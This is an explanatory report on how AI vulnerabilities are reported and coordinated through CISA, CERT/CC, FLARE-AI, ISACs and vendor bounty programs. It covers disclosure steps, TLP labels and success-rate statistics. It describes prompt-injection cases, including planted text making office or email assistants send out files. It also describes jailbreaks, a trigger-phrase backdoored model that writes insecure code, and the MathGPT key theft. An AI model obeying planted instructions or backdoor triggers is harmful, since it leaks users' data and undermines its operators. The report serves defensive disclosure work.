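# Government and sector channels for sharing AI vulnerability information

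## Kinds of AI flaw and the bodies that receive reports

Channels for sharing AI vulnerability information are the reporting desks, databases, member organizations and legal duties through which people who find a weakness in an AI system tell those who can fix it or defend against it. Governments provide some of them. The US has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the EU has a public vulnerability database and laws that require companies to report. Industries run others, such as the membership bodies through which banks or water utilities warn each other of attacks.

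Most of these reporting channels were developed for ordinary software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems that take reports about AI, consulted 49 experts, and concluded that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for software. They were building their own reporting tool, so they had some interest in portraying the current state as bad. Still, many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

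### Three meanings of "AI vulnerability"

An AI flaw is any weakness in an AI system that lets someone make it act against the interests of its operator or users. The flaw can be in the code or in the model's behavior, and its location determines who can address it.

A *software flaw in an AI product* is an ordinary coding or configuration error in the programs that run or surround a model. In September 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer published details of one in Mistral Vibe, a coding assistant that runs commands on the user's computer. Vibe approves some commands without asking the user and should confine them to the user's workspace. Its list of approved commands had grown by 31 entries with no check on the file path, so those commands could access files anywhere on the machine. A programmer can add the missing check and ship a new version without changing the model.

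A *behavioral flaw* is a weakness in what the model itself does, and no single line of code explains it. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant read its email. An attacker sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address, and the assistant obeys, because the model does not reliably separate its operator's instructions from text it was only supposed to read. Security people call this prompt injection. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give up its safeguards, is a behavioral flaw too. The supplier can retrain the model, filter what goes in and out, or restrict what the assistant may do, but it has no faulty line to correct. (Real attacks often need both kinds of flaw. A missing path check like Vibe's becomes much more dangerous if planted text can talk the model into issuing the wrong command.)

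An *AI-found flaw* is a weakness in any software that an AI system discovered. The software itself may contain no AI. In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traced the history from a statement by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language. Reviews with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI had made the danger plain that summer. The tools deserve only part of the credit, because the history of one flaw went back to an outside audit in 2024, after which PHP's security team argued over the side effects of every possible fix and the work kept stalling. PHP's own maintainers had to make the repair, since the flaws were not in the AI companies' products. Findings like these can travel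 through the normal software channels, but AI changes how many arrive and how fast. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, deals with that change in volume and speed.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means first telling the party that can fix a flaw, and publishing only after a fix exists or an agreed date has arrived. Attackers and defenders learn of a published flaw at the same time, and defenders can do little about it without a patch.

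CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* names five roles: the finder, the reporter (often the same person), the vendor, the coordinator, and the deployer, meaning whoever has to install the fix. Government guidance usually calls the vendor the supplier. The fullest recent account of the supplier's side is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Put together, the two give roughly this sequence:

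1. The finder writes up the flaw, ideally with a minimal demonstration and an estimate of the impact, and sends it to the supplier.
2. The supplier acknowledges the report, within two or three business days if it follows CISA's suggestion. It then checks that the flaw is real and ranks it against its other work.
3. The supplier develops a fix and lets the finder test it. If the flaw touches several suppliers, a coordinator passes information between them and tries to hold them to one schedule.
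4. The parties publish together. A good advisory lists the affected products and versions, the root cause, the severity and the remedy.
5. Deployers install the fix.

The process can still fail at step 5, since an unpatched machine is now exposed to a publicly known flaw. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get the patch. CISA warns suppliers against silent fixes, which repair a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes, because fewer customers install an update when they don't know what it is for.

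The *embargo* is the time between report and publication, during which everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it from the public. Suppliers and finders negotiate its length. According to CISA, a longer embargo is not always safer, because attackers may find the flaw themselves in the meantime and each extra participant makes a leak more likely.

Both dangers were visible in the PHP case. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported the flaws on August 11. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, also found them in audits, so attackers with similar tools presumably could have as well. The flaws stayed secret for about ten weeks. Two days before the release, rumors began on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The foundation moved publication forward by a day. According to the foundation, a software distributor called Chainguard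 put out copies of PHP containing the fix on the morning of the release, so anyone could study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

*PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches were out. The evidence doesn't show that the leak caused all of these attempts. The foundation had been watching the attack code that circulated the evening before and found none that worked.

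### CVE identifiers and the Traffic Light Protocol

The two PHP flaws have the numbers CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. A *CVE identifier* (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public number of one specific disclosed vulnerability, so that a supplier, a news site and a hospital's IT department know they mean the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers. Many of these organizations are suppliers, who number flaws in their own products. A finder or supplier without that status can request a number from the CVE program. Each number has a record that describes the flaw, and CISA asks that the record also give the root cause and a severity estimate. A flaw without a CVE record is easy to overlook, and CISA describes these records as a prerequisite for the US government's own vulnerability response.

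The *Traffic Light Protocol* (TLP) governs who may see information before an embargo allows it to become public, or afterwards if it stays sensitive. The sender puts one of the protocol's color labels on a document, email or conversation. FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, published the current version in August 2022. It has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The definitions below follow CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022).

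| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organization and its clients, where they need to know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organization only |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but no public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If a sender gives an AMBER report to a sector's sharing center, the center's management may pass it to the members, but an ordinary member may not pass it to other members. With AMBER+STRICT, even the management has to ask the sender first. CISA notes that TLP is not legally binding, so the system relies on trust. CISA also notes that TLP does not override legal obligations, so a company must still report what the law requires, even if the information is labeled AMBER.

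### Who can receive a report

The *supplier* is normally the only recipient that can fix the flaw, which is why disclosure starts there.

A *coordinator* is a neutral body between the finder of a flaw and the suppliers. CERT/CC does this work through a web platform called VINCE. It can find out which other suppliers' products have the flaw, bring those suppliers into the same case and publish a warning when they are ready, but it can't patch their products.

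*National cybersecurity agencies* such as CISA also coordinate, and they can warn a whole country, as CISA did when it issued an alert on the PHP flaws the day the patches came out. They can compel fewer organizations than they can warn. In the US, for example, a binding directive requires federal civilian agencies to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, but it does not apply to private companies. A *CSIRT*, or computer security incident response team, helps organizations deal with intrusions, and a national one often takes vulnerability reports too, as JPCERT/CC does in Japan. The two categories overlap, and CISA counts itself among the national CSIRTs.

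An *ISAC*, or information sharing and analysis center, warns the firms in one sector. Many of its messages are routine. For example, WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), a notice labeled TLP:CLEAR, announced the disclosure guide to the water sector one day after CISA and its partners released it.

Within the limits of its statute, a *regulator* can demand information or corrective action from a company and penalize a refusal, but it will not write the patch. Government *AI safety and security institutes*, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, can test an attack on several companies' models, which a finder with access to one model cannot do.

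### Why behavioral flaws fit badly

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued early on that flaws in machine-learning models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need their own disclosure process.

Reports of AI flaws can be hard to validate because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can break its safeguards on one attempt and fail on the next. A supplier that tries a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal may close a valid report. The finder therefore has to report a success rate (say, 14 successes in 50 attempts) and the exact conditions, which can be hard to specify. Claude, for instance, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version, the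 access route and even the location to repair a flaw, yet most reporting forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name.

The fix is also a matter of degree. When PHP's maintainers close a hole, the old attack stops working, and anyone can check. Retraining a model against a jailbreak might instead cut the jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 2%. That is a real improvement, but an attacker who automates a thousand attempts would still expect about twenty successes, and a reworded jailbreak may succeed more often. Coordinated disclosure ties publication to a fix, but there is no agreed success rate at which a jailbreak counts as fixed.

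The number of suppliers also complicates reporting. Some attacks work on many companies' models at once, and many products run on the same underlying model. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, points out that a person who reports a problem in one system isn't checking whether every other vendor has the same weakness. The company that receives the report may not pass it on either. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. So the finder either files the same report repeatedly, in different forms, or tells one company and leaves the rest exposed. Telling every vendor also carries a risk, since an embargo with thirty participants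 will probably leak.

CISA's guide describes a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration, and a model's tendency to follow planted instructions does not clearly fit any of these categories. Behavioral flaws are not entirely excluded, though. McIlvenny says CERT/CC can issue CVE identifiers and public notes for flaws reported to it through FLARE-AI, a tool Longpre and colleagues built that sends one standardized report to several recipients.

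### Vulnerabilities and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness, whether or not anyone has used it. Longpre and colleagues define an *incident* as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. For example, a researcher who shows on a test mailbox that an email assistant obeys hidden text has found a vulnerability. An incident occurs if a thief uses the same trick to collect a company's invoices.

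Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, propose dividing AI incidents into attacks that compromise an AI system's security and harm from misuse or malfunction without such a compromise. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice is a malfunction, and a security team may well have no procedure for it. For attacks, NIST's working definition covers events that "actually or imminently" jeopardize a system or its information, so a near miss can count.

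Incidents and vulnerabilities carry different legal duties. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, and a weakness that has caused no harm does not trigger it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to have a disclosure policy before anything goes wrong, and to report a vulnerability once they learn that attackers are exploiting it.

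## Sorting a finding and choosing its first recipient

The obvious recipient of a report is the company whose name is on the AI product, but that company may be unable to fix the flaw. It may also exclude such flaws from its reporting program, or accept them only under a secrecy agreement that makes it risky for the finder to warn anyone else. A finder can avoid most of these dead ends by answering five questions before sending anything. Four invented findings serve as examples:

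- A malformed request makes an open-source model server run commands of the sender's choosing. (A model server is the program that loads a model and answers requests to it over a network.)
- A jailbreak works on several suppliers' models.
- A public hub offers a poisoned open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. It behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in the input, and then it writes insecure code.
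- An office assistant reads a document with hidden instructions and sends its user's files to an outsider.

### Who can fix it?

The report should go first to whoever controls the part that has to change. For the office assistant, that is its supplier, even if another company trained the model inside it. The supplier can block the assistant from sending files to outside addresses, whereas the model's developer can only make the model less likely to obey planted text.

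Whoever finds a poisoned model should tell the hub first, because the person who uploaded it may be the attacker. The hub can't repair the model, but it can take it down. Removal doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded. Maple, Yucel and colleagues consider attacks on open-weight models especially risky to publish because nobody can patch every copy centrally (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026).

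Sometimes the right supplier has no public channel for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no such channel. The share was 8% among companies that provide models and 68% among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms. When the supplier has no channel, the finder can start with a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

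### Does it break confidentiality, integrity or availability?

A flaw breaks confidentiality if it exposes data to the wrong people, integrity if it lets someone change data or the system's behavior without permission, and availability if it takes a service down. If a flaw does any of these, the supplier will probably accept a report through its ordinary security channel. Otherwise the finder needs a channel for model safety, which many suppliers don't have.

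Piao and colleagues counted how many vendors' policies accepted each type of flaw, among those that mentioned it. Unauthorized access to data was in scope in all nine policies that mentioned it, prompt injection in 10 of 14, and jailbreaks in only 3 of 11. These counts are small and date from 2025. As a reason for exclusion, Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and five vendors excluded flaws that nobody could reproduce reliably.

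A report on the office assistant should therefore open with the leak rather than the words "prompt injection", and show that a test file left the account. Some companies have since widened what they accept. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in April that a new OpenAI program accepts prompt injection and data leaks by its agents even when they don't qualify as traditional vulnerabilities. The program pays up to $20,000 for severe issues that OpenAI can reproduce.

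### Does it work on other suppliers' models?

If a flaw affects several suppliers, the finder has to choose between writing to each of them and handing the case to a coordinator. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from outward signs such as timing. It reports disclosing the attack to 28 model providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed defenses. Other providers declined to, and several never answered despite repeated attempts to reach them.

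Providers that dismiss a first report may respond differently to a later one. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to extract the reasoning records of several providers' models. Another researcher, Green, had reported the underlying weakness in May 2026 and said the providers saw no security implications. The later team sent them full technical details and early results from a scan of public datasets, which had recovered real secrets. Every provider acknowledged that report, and afterwards the team could no longer carry out the attack. The recovered secrets may be why the second report got a different response.

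Secrecy terms matter most for flaws that affect more than one supplier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both programs require a nondisclosure agreement, and it is unclear whether a participant may tell a second developer about the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs a nonprofit that tests models, so they have a stake in better terms, but they quote the companies' own clauses.

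A finder should read those terms before submitting. Other routes allow more sharing. The policy of Anthropic's old disclosure program, which closed to new reports in May, encouraged finders to send a separate report to every affected company (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's newer program for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack help from its Fable 5 model requires no nondisclosure agreement and lets researchers tell other vendors.

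### Is anyone exploiting it?

Once attackers are using a flaw, the finder should tell the supplier and a national agency such as CISA at the same time, because defenders can't wait for the supplier to finish its review. In the EU, exploitation can also start a legal reporting deadline for the supplier.

The time available may be very short. Attackers exploited a code-execution flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI pipelines, within 20 hours of the public advisory, according to *Policy Pulse*.

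Finders often can't tell whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, but they usually know whether its details are already public. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities. Of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's had a field for it, so a finder should include it unprompted.

### Could the details help someone do serious harm?

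This question affects what the first message contains as well as who receives it. Maple and colleagues distinguish between information that documents a weakness and information that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. They published overall results and broad categories of attack, but kept the exact prompts, templates and code for authorized reviewers. They also treated each decision to publish as irreversible. A finder can similarly describe the type of flaw and its effect in the first message, then ask for a secure way to send the rest.

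Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Its four criteria make a useful checklist: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for ease of obtaining, which lowers its severity. A jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools attackers already have counts as informational, without further scoring.

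Child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, needs separate treatment because possessing it or submitting it, even as evidence, may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues designed their reporting form to block such submissions and direct people to specialized authorities.

### The four findings sorted

| Question | Model server | Jailbreak | Poisoned model | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
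| Who can fix it? | The project's maintainers | Each model's developer | The hub can only remove it | The assistant's supplier |
| What does it break? | Potentially all three properties | Often none | Integrity | Confidentiality |
| Other suppliers? | Those that ship the server | Yes | Those that built on the model | Perhaps, if their assistants have similar access |
| Exploited? | Not known | Check public forums | Assume so | Not known |
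| Dangerous details? | Yes, until users patch | Depends on what it unlocks | The trigger phrase | Yes, until the supplier acts |
| First recipient | The maintainers' private security contact | The developers, with a coordinator | The hub | The supplier's security team |

The bug in the model server is the easiest finding to sort, because the server is ordinary software. The main mistake to avoid is posting it on the project's bug tracker. Open-source projects often discuss bugs in public, so that would amount to publishing it. The maintainers may not know which companies include the server in their products, and CERT/CC can help find those companies.

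A jailbreak is the hardest finding to route, and its first recipient depends on what it unlocks. If it yields cyberattack help from Fable 5, Anthropic will accept it through its open program. For jailbreaks that yield help with a chemical weapon, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no good direct route to any developer for a finder who won't sign a nondisclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon to xAI's safety address, and received only an automated reply. A finder without a good direct route may do better to report first to a coordinator or a government AI institute that tests such attacks.

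### What a flaw report contains

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, argues that AI companies need outside researchers to find flaws and should make reporting easier. Coauthors Longpre and Appel (2025) summarized its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The paper proposes a standard AI Flaw Report that would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and carry tags that help the recipient set priorities. For a flaw in a model's outputs, the finder would add statistics on how often the bad output appears.

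FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that came out of this work, has a form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The statistics are optional there, but a report on a behavior that varies between attempts needs them. A usable one gives:

- the model's exact version, the access route and the dates of the trials, because a supplier can change a hosted model at any time;
- the settings, including any standing instructions, the tools available to the model, and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of words;
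- the input, or a safe description of it, and whether each trial began in a fresh conversation;
- the number of trials, counting the failures;
- the rule for what counts as a success, and whether a person or another model applied it;
- the success rate with its margin of error;
- the rate of the same bad behavior without the attack.

Finders can easily forget the last item. The eight systems that Maple and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to about 11% of plain harmful requests and about 19% of requests with a jailbreak added. A finder who reported only the 19% would attribute to the jailbreak many failures that happen without it.

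### A worked example: 14 successes in 50 trials

Suppose the office assistant leaked the test file in 14 of 50 trials. The observed success rate is 14/50, or 28%, but another 50 trials would probably give a somewhat different number. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

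(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.28 and n = 50, the interval is (0.318 ± 0.130) / 1.077, or about 17% to 42%. The finder can write "14 successes in 50 trials, 28%, 95% interval 17% to 42%." With 500 trials at the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 32%. For a first report, 50 trials are usually enough, since even the lower bound, a leak in about one trial out of six, is serious.

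The supplier can also use the measured rate to decide how many attempts to make. At a true rate of 28%, a single attempt fails 72% of the time. Ten attempts would all fail about 4% of the time, or about 15% of the time if the true rate is at the bottom of the interval. Similarly, if the supplier runs 50 trials on a repaired version and sees no leak, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, because a flaw with that rate would produce no leaks in about one of every twenty sets of 50 trials.

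The interval accounts only for random variation. It assumes that the trials were independent and ran under the same conditions, so ten trials on each of five documents would give the supplier less information than the formula suggests. It also assumes that someone counted the successes correctly. A leaked file is easy to recognize, but finders often use a second model to judge whether an answer to a jailbreak is harmful, and Maple and colleagues found that such judges tend to mark safe answers as unsafe. If 10 of 50 answers were harmful and the judge flagged those plus one in ten of the rest, the finder would count 14 successes, or 28%, when the true rate was 20%. Maple and colleagues held back their most detailed results for individual systems partly because they couldn't yet include judging mistakes in their margins of error.

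### The proposed coordination center

Longpre and Appel also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center. A finder would send one report, and the center would pass it to everyone involved in the fix, such as developers, the hubs and hosting services that distribute models, makers of apps built on them, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the team planned to build a prototype website and was talking to partners about a pilot of the center.

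Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a website for reporting AI flaws, on July 1, 2026 (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. At its release, the site was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. For the rest, a finder could download the report and send it by hand.

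No single body does everything the proposal assigned to the center, though CERT/CC comes closest. According to Carnegie Mellon University, an AI security incident response team helps CERT/CC review the reports that arrive through FLARE-AI. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks on one public scale and notify all affected developers at once. They noted that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, can share such information under an existing agreement. The members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for figures on how much the members use the agreement.

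A central body would be an attractive target for attackers because it would store unrepaired flaws. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and designed FLARE-AI to work without keeping reports on a server. That protects the reports, but FLARE-AI is a form, so someone would still have to negotiate any embargo among competing companies.

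## Reporting to CISA and the CERT Coordination Center

In the US, a finder who needs help from someone other than the supplier can turn to CISA or CERT/CC. CISA sponsors the public notes in which CERT/CC describes vulnerabilities, but the two differ in which findings they accept. CISA's AI guidance leaves out most jailbreaks, while CERT/CC has published notes on several.

### The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook

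CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on January 14, 2025. The playbook came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA program through which companies and government agencies plan for and respond to attacks together. In 2024, JCDC ran two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through their response to an invented attack on an AI system. Microsoft hosted one and the AI data company Scale AI hosted the other. CISA says about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and international partners took part. According to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise also tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that use AI.

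The National Security Agency's AI Security Center was one of the government partners. Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Stability AI endorsed the playbook in CISA's announcement. All but Stability AI sell security products, which may help explain why the playbook reads like a guide to intrusions with some AI questions added.

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI enables or creates, or of information on any of these systems. A near miss can count, as it can under NIST's definition. An attack can also count if it leaves the model untouched but uses it to reach something else, such as the files an AI office assistant can open.

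CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) excludes AI safety issues, such as risks to human life, health, property and the environment, from the playbook's scope. It also excludes fairness and ethics. CISA tells organizations to handle such risks through their own procedures.

The boundary is awkward in practice. If planted text makes an office assistant leak files, confidentiality has failed and the playbook applies. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the danger is to human life, and the system may have lost no data and kept running normally. On a plain reading, that finding is out of scope. An attack that makes a water utility's AI controller add too much chlorine would be both a security incident and a danger to life. It presumably qualifies as a security incident, but the fact sheet doesn't discuss mixed cases.

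### Where to send what

The right route into CISA depends on whether the sender has a new vulnerability, an incident, or only a general observation about attackers.

CISA takes reports of unpublished vulnerabilities through the "Report a Vulnerability" form on its coordinated disclosure page. It also invites JCDC partners to email a checklist that covers vulnerabilities. The email can describe a working demonstration of an attack if the demonstration is already public, but CISA wants unpublished or little-known demonstrations to go through the form because they are sensitive.

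A JCDC partner can report an incident by emailing the checklist, or by submitting CISA's encrypted web form and then notifying its JCDC contact by email. Organizations outside JCDC may write to the program's general address. CISA says it welcomes incomplete reports.

Partners can share general threat information with CISA even if no incident has occurred. CISA asks them to report malicious activity they have noticed and to share trends, their own assessments, and upcoming publications. For instance, an AI company might see the same unusual prompts arriving from hundreds of new accounts and report the pattern before any of the prompts succeeds.

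All of this is voluntary, and the playbook doesn't replace any legal duty to report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some of the information.

### The checklist and the MathGPT example

The checklist for incidents and vulnerabilities has nine parts, and much of it would apply to any break-in. CISA asks how and when the attacker got in and what technical traces remain, such as internet addresses, domains and file hashes (short codes that identify a file). Other defenders can search their own systems for these traces. CISA also asks how far the attacker moved through the network, what data left it, which sectors are affected, and who was responsible. It asks whether the sender saw the event directly or heard of it from another organization, and whether anyone has confirmed that the activity was malicious.

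The questions specific to AI are spread across several parts:

- the model's name, version, task, architecture and source, and anything known about its training data;
- the agents, copilots or outside platforms involved, and what the AI application had access to;
- the external systems that the model could reach directly;
- the adversarial prompt, together with a response that shows the attack worked;
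- the repair, such as rolling back to an earlier version of the model.

The checklist has no entry for a success rate or number of trials. This omission is reasonable for a completed intrusion, where the attack has already worked, but it is a gap for a newly found behavioral flaw. Anyone reporting such a flaw should add both figures to the technical section.

The playbook uses a real case, MathGPT, to show how to complete the checklist. MathGPT was a small public web application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer math questions. Because GPT-3 was bad at exact arithmetic, the application had it turn each question into Python code and then ran the code. In January 2023 a researcher, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, showed that a user could make the model write code unrelated to math. Stumpp obtained the application's secret key for GPT-3 and could also make the application hang. The public facts of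 the case would fill in the main parts of the checklist roughly as follows.

| Part of the checklist | MathGPT |
|---|---|
| Incident or vulnerability | A vulnerability that a researcher confirmed on the live application |
| Detection | The researcher told the application's team |
| AI system | GPT-3, inside an application that ran the code the model wrote |
| Affected parties | Mainly the application's operator |
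| Impact | Exposure of the key; possible costs and loss of service |
| Mitigation | The team filtered some prompts and replaced the key |
| Attacker | A known researcher with no apparent malicious aim |
| Technical data | The prompts, the code they produced and the results |

The case also shows why the questions about access matter. A model that writes bad Python does little damage if nobody runs it, but MathGPT ran the code on a machine that held a valuable key. Filtering prompts made the known attacks harder. Running the code in an isolated environment without the key would have protected the operator even against unforeseen prompts.

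Some fields in the playbook's version contain the entry "Unknown/Not Willing to Share". It lets a company send a partial report without explaining the gaps, which probably brings in more reports, though CISA can't tell from it whether the company lacks the information or is withholding it. CISA might help a company find out which version of a model an attacker used, but if the company knows and won't tell, CISA has to look elsewhere or persuade it. A former official of the Department of Homeland Security and US Cyber Command argued in CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration* that the playbook's success would depend on trust, and the combined entry is one example of that dependence.

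### What CISA does with a report

Suppose a water utility discovers that hidden text in an emailed document made its AI office assistant send files to an outside domain. The utility isn't a JCDC partner, so it emails JCDC the domain, the time of the transfer, the document and the assistant's response.

CISA first combines the report with others it holds and checks its accuracy, including whether the utility's logs support it and whether the domain exists. CISA then removes details that would identify the victim. Here, those are the utility's name and probably the text of the document, if it mentions a local project. Next, CISA adds context from other sources, a step it calls enrichment. An analyst might find that two other organizations have reported the same domain, or that it belongs to a group already known for stealing credentials.

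CISA can now send out a warning more useful than the original email. The warning may go to companies, federal agencies, state and local governments, or international partners, within the limits of the report's Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label. If the utility had chosen TLP:AMBER+STRICT, CISA would need its permission before warning another utility. A sender that wants others to benefit should pick the least restrictive label it can accept, and perhaps separate the domain, which everyone should block, from the details of its own systems.

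Most reports need no more than this, but when a case does, CISA moves to what the playbook calls enhanced coordination. CISA gives no numerical threshold, such as a number of victims, and says it chooses its actions as the situation develops. It may find and notify other victims, share ways of detecting the attack, work with partners against the attacker's servers, or offer direct help. It can do several of these at once.

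The playbook's example is an attack on PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models. PyTorch's test builds relied on a component called torchtriton, which the project kept in its own repository. In December 2022 someone used a technique called dependency confusion, uploading a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public repository for Python code. The standard installer gave the public package priority, so anyone who used it to install a test build on Linux between December 25 and December 30 could get the malicious version, which collected data such as login keys and sent it to an outside server. The PyTorch team warned its users, removed the dependency and gave the component a new name.

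No single victim could have handled this attack alone, because the PyTorch team had to change the build, PyPI had to deal with the false package, and every affected user had to delete it and replace any stolen keys. Many of those users would not have known they were affected. CISA's list of actions fits such a case well because the agency can distribute the package's hash and the server's address to organizations that don't follow PyTorch's announcements.

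Neither example is a borderline case for the playbook. The PyTorch attack didn't involve a misbehaving model. MathGPT's model did misbehave, but the damage was a stolen key and a stalled server, which any security team would recognize. The playbook is less helpful to someone whose finding consists only of a model's output.

### Whether the playbook is in use

When the playbook came out, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates. She left office six days later. It is unclear whether CISA has revised the playbook since, how many reports it has received through it, or whether JCDC's AI group still works as it did in 2024.

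The available signs suggest some neglect. In September 2025, eight months after publication, CISA's web page about the exercises still described the playbook as forthcoming. The NSA center that the playbook lists as a partner and contact has been renamed, according to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, so at least that entry is out of date. CISA has also lost many staff. None of this shows that the group has stopped working, since agencies often forget to update web pages and much of JCDC's work is confidential by design. CISA as a whole is still active on disclosure, as shown by its 2026 guide for suppliers and its alert on the PHP flaws.

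A finder is better off using CISA's web forms than an email address from early 2025, and sending the report to at least one other recipient. If CISA doesn't reply, CERT/CC is the natural alternative for a vulnerability.

### How CERT/CC runs a case with several suppliers

Longpre and colleagues compared the two bodies' reporting forms. The CISA form they examined, which is for security incidents, has 18 to 20 required fields and doesn't allow anonymous reports or provide for public disclosure. CERT/CC's form has 13 required fields and does both. The comparison is slightly unfair to CISA, which has other forms, but a researcher who wants to stay anonymous or to see a flaw published has good reason to start with CERT/CC. Few AI researchers seem to know this. In interviews for the same study, they were less aware of CERT/CC and CISA than software security experts were.

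CERT/CC handles cases on VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which Gold Eagle also uses. For the flawed model server from the earlier examples, CERT/CC would open a case and bring in the finder, the maintainers and any companies it can identify that sell products containing the server. They can discuss the flaw there without each company corresponding separately with the finder. Each supplier can state whether the flaw affects it and add a comment for the public note.

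The hardest part is often working out whom to include in the case. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the whole process as asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. For example, a maintainer may mention a company that sells a modified version of the server, and that company may have supplied it to a hospital software firm.

CERT/CC's general policy is to publish after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists, though it can choose another date if circumstances require. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, after publication MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the CVE list, updates the flaw's record, and the US National Vulnerability Database then adds information such as a severity score. CERT/CC calls this description very idealized.

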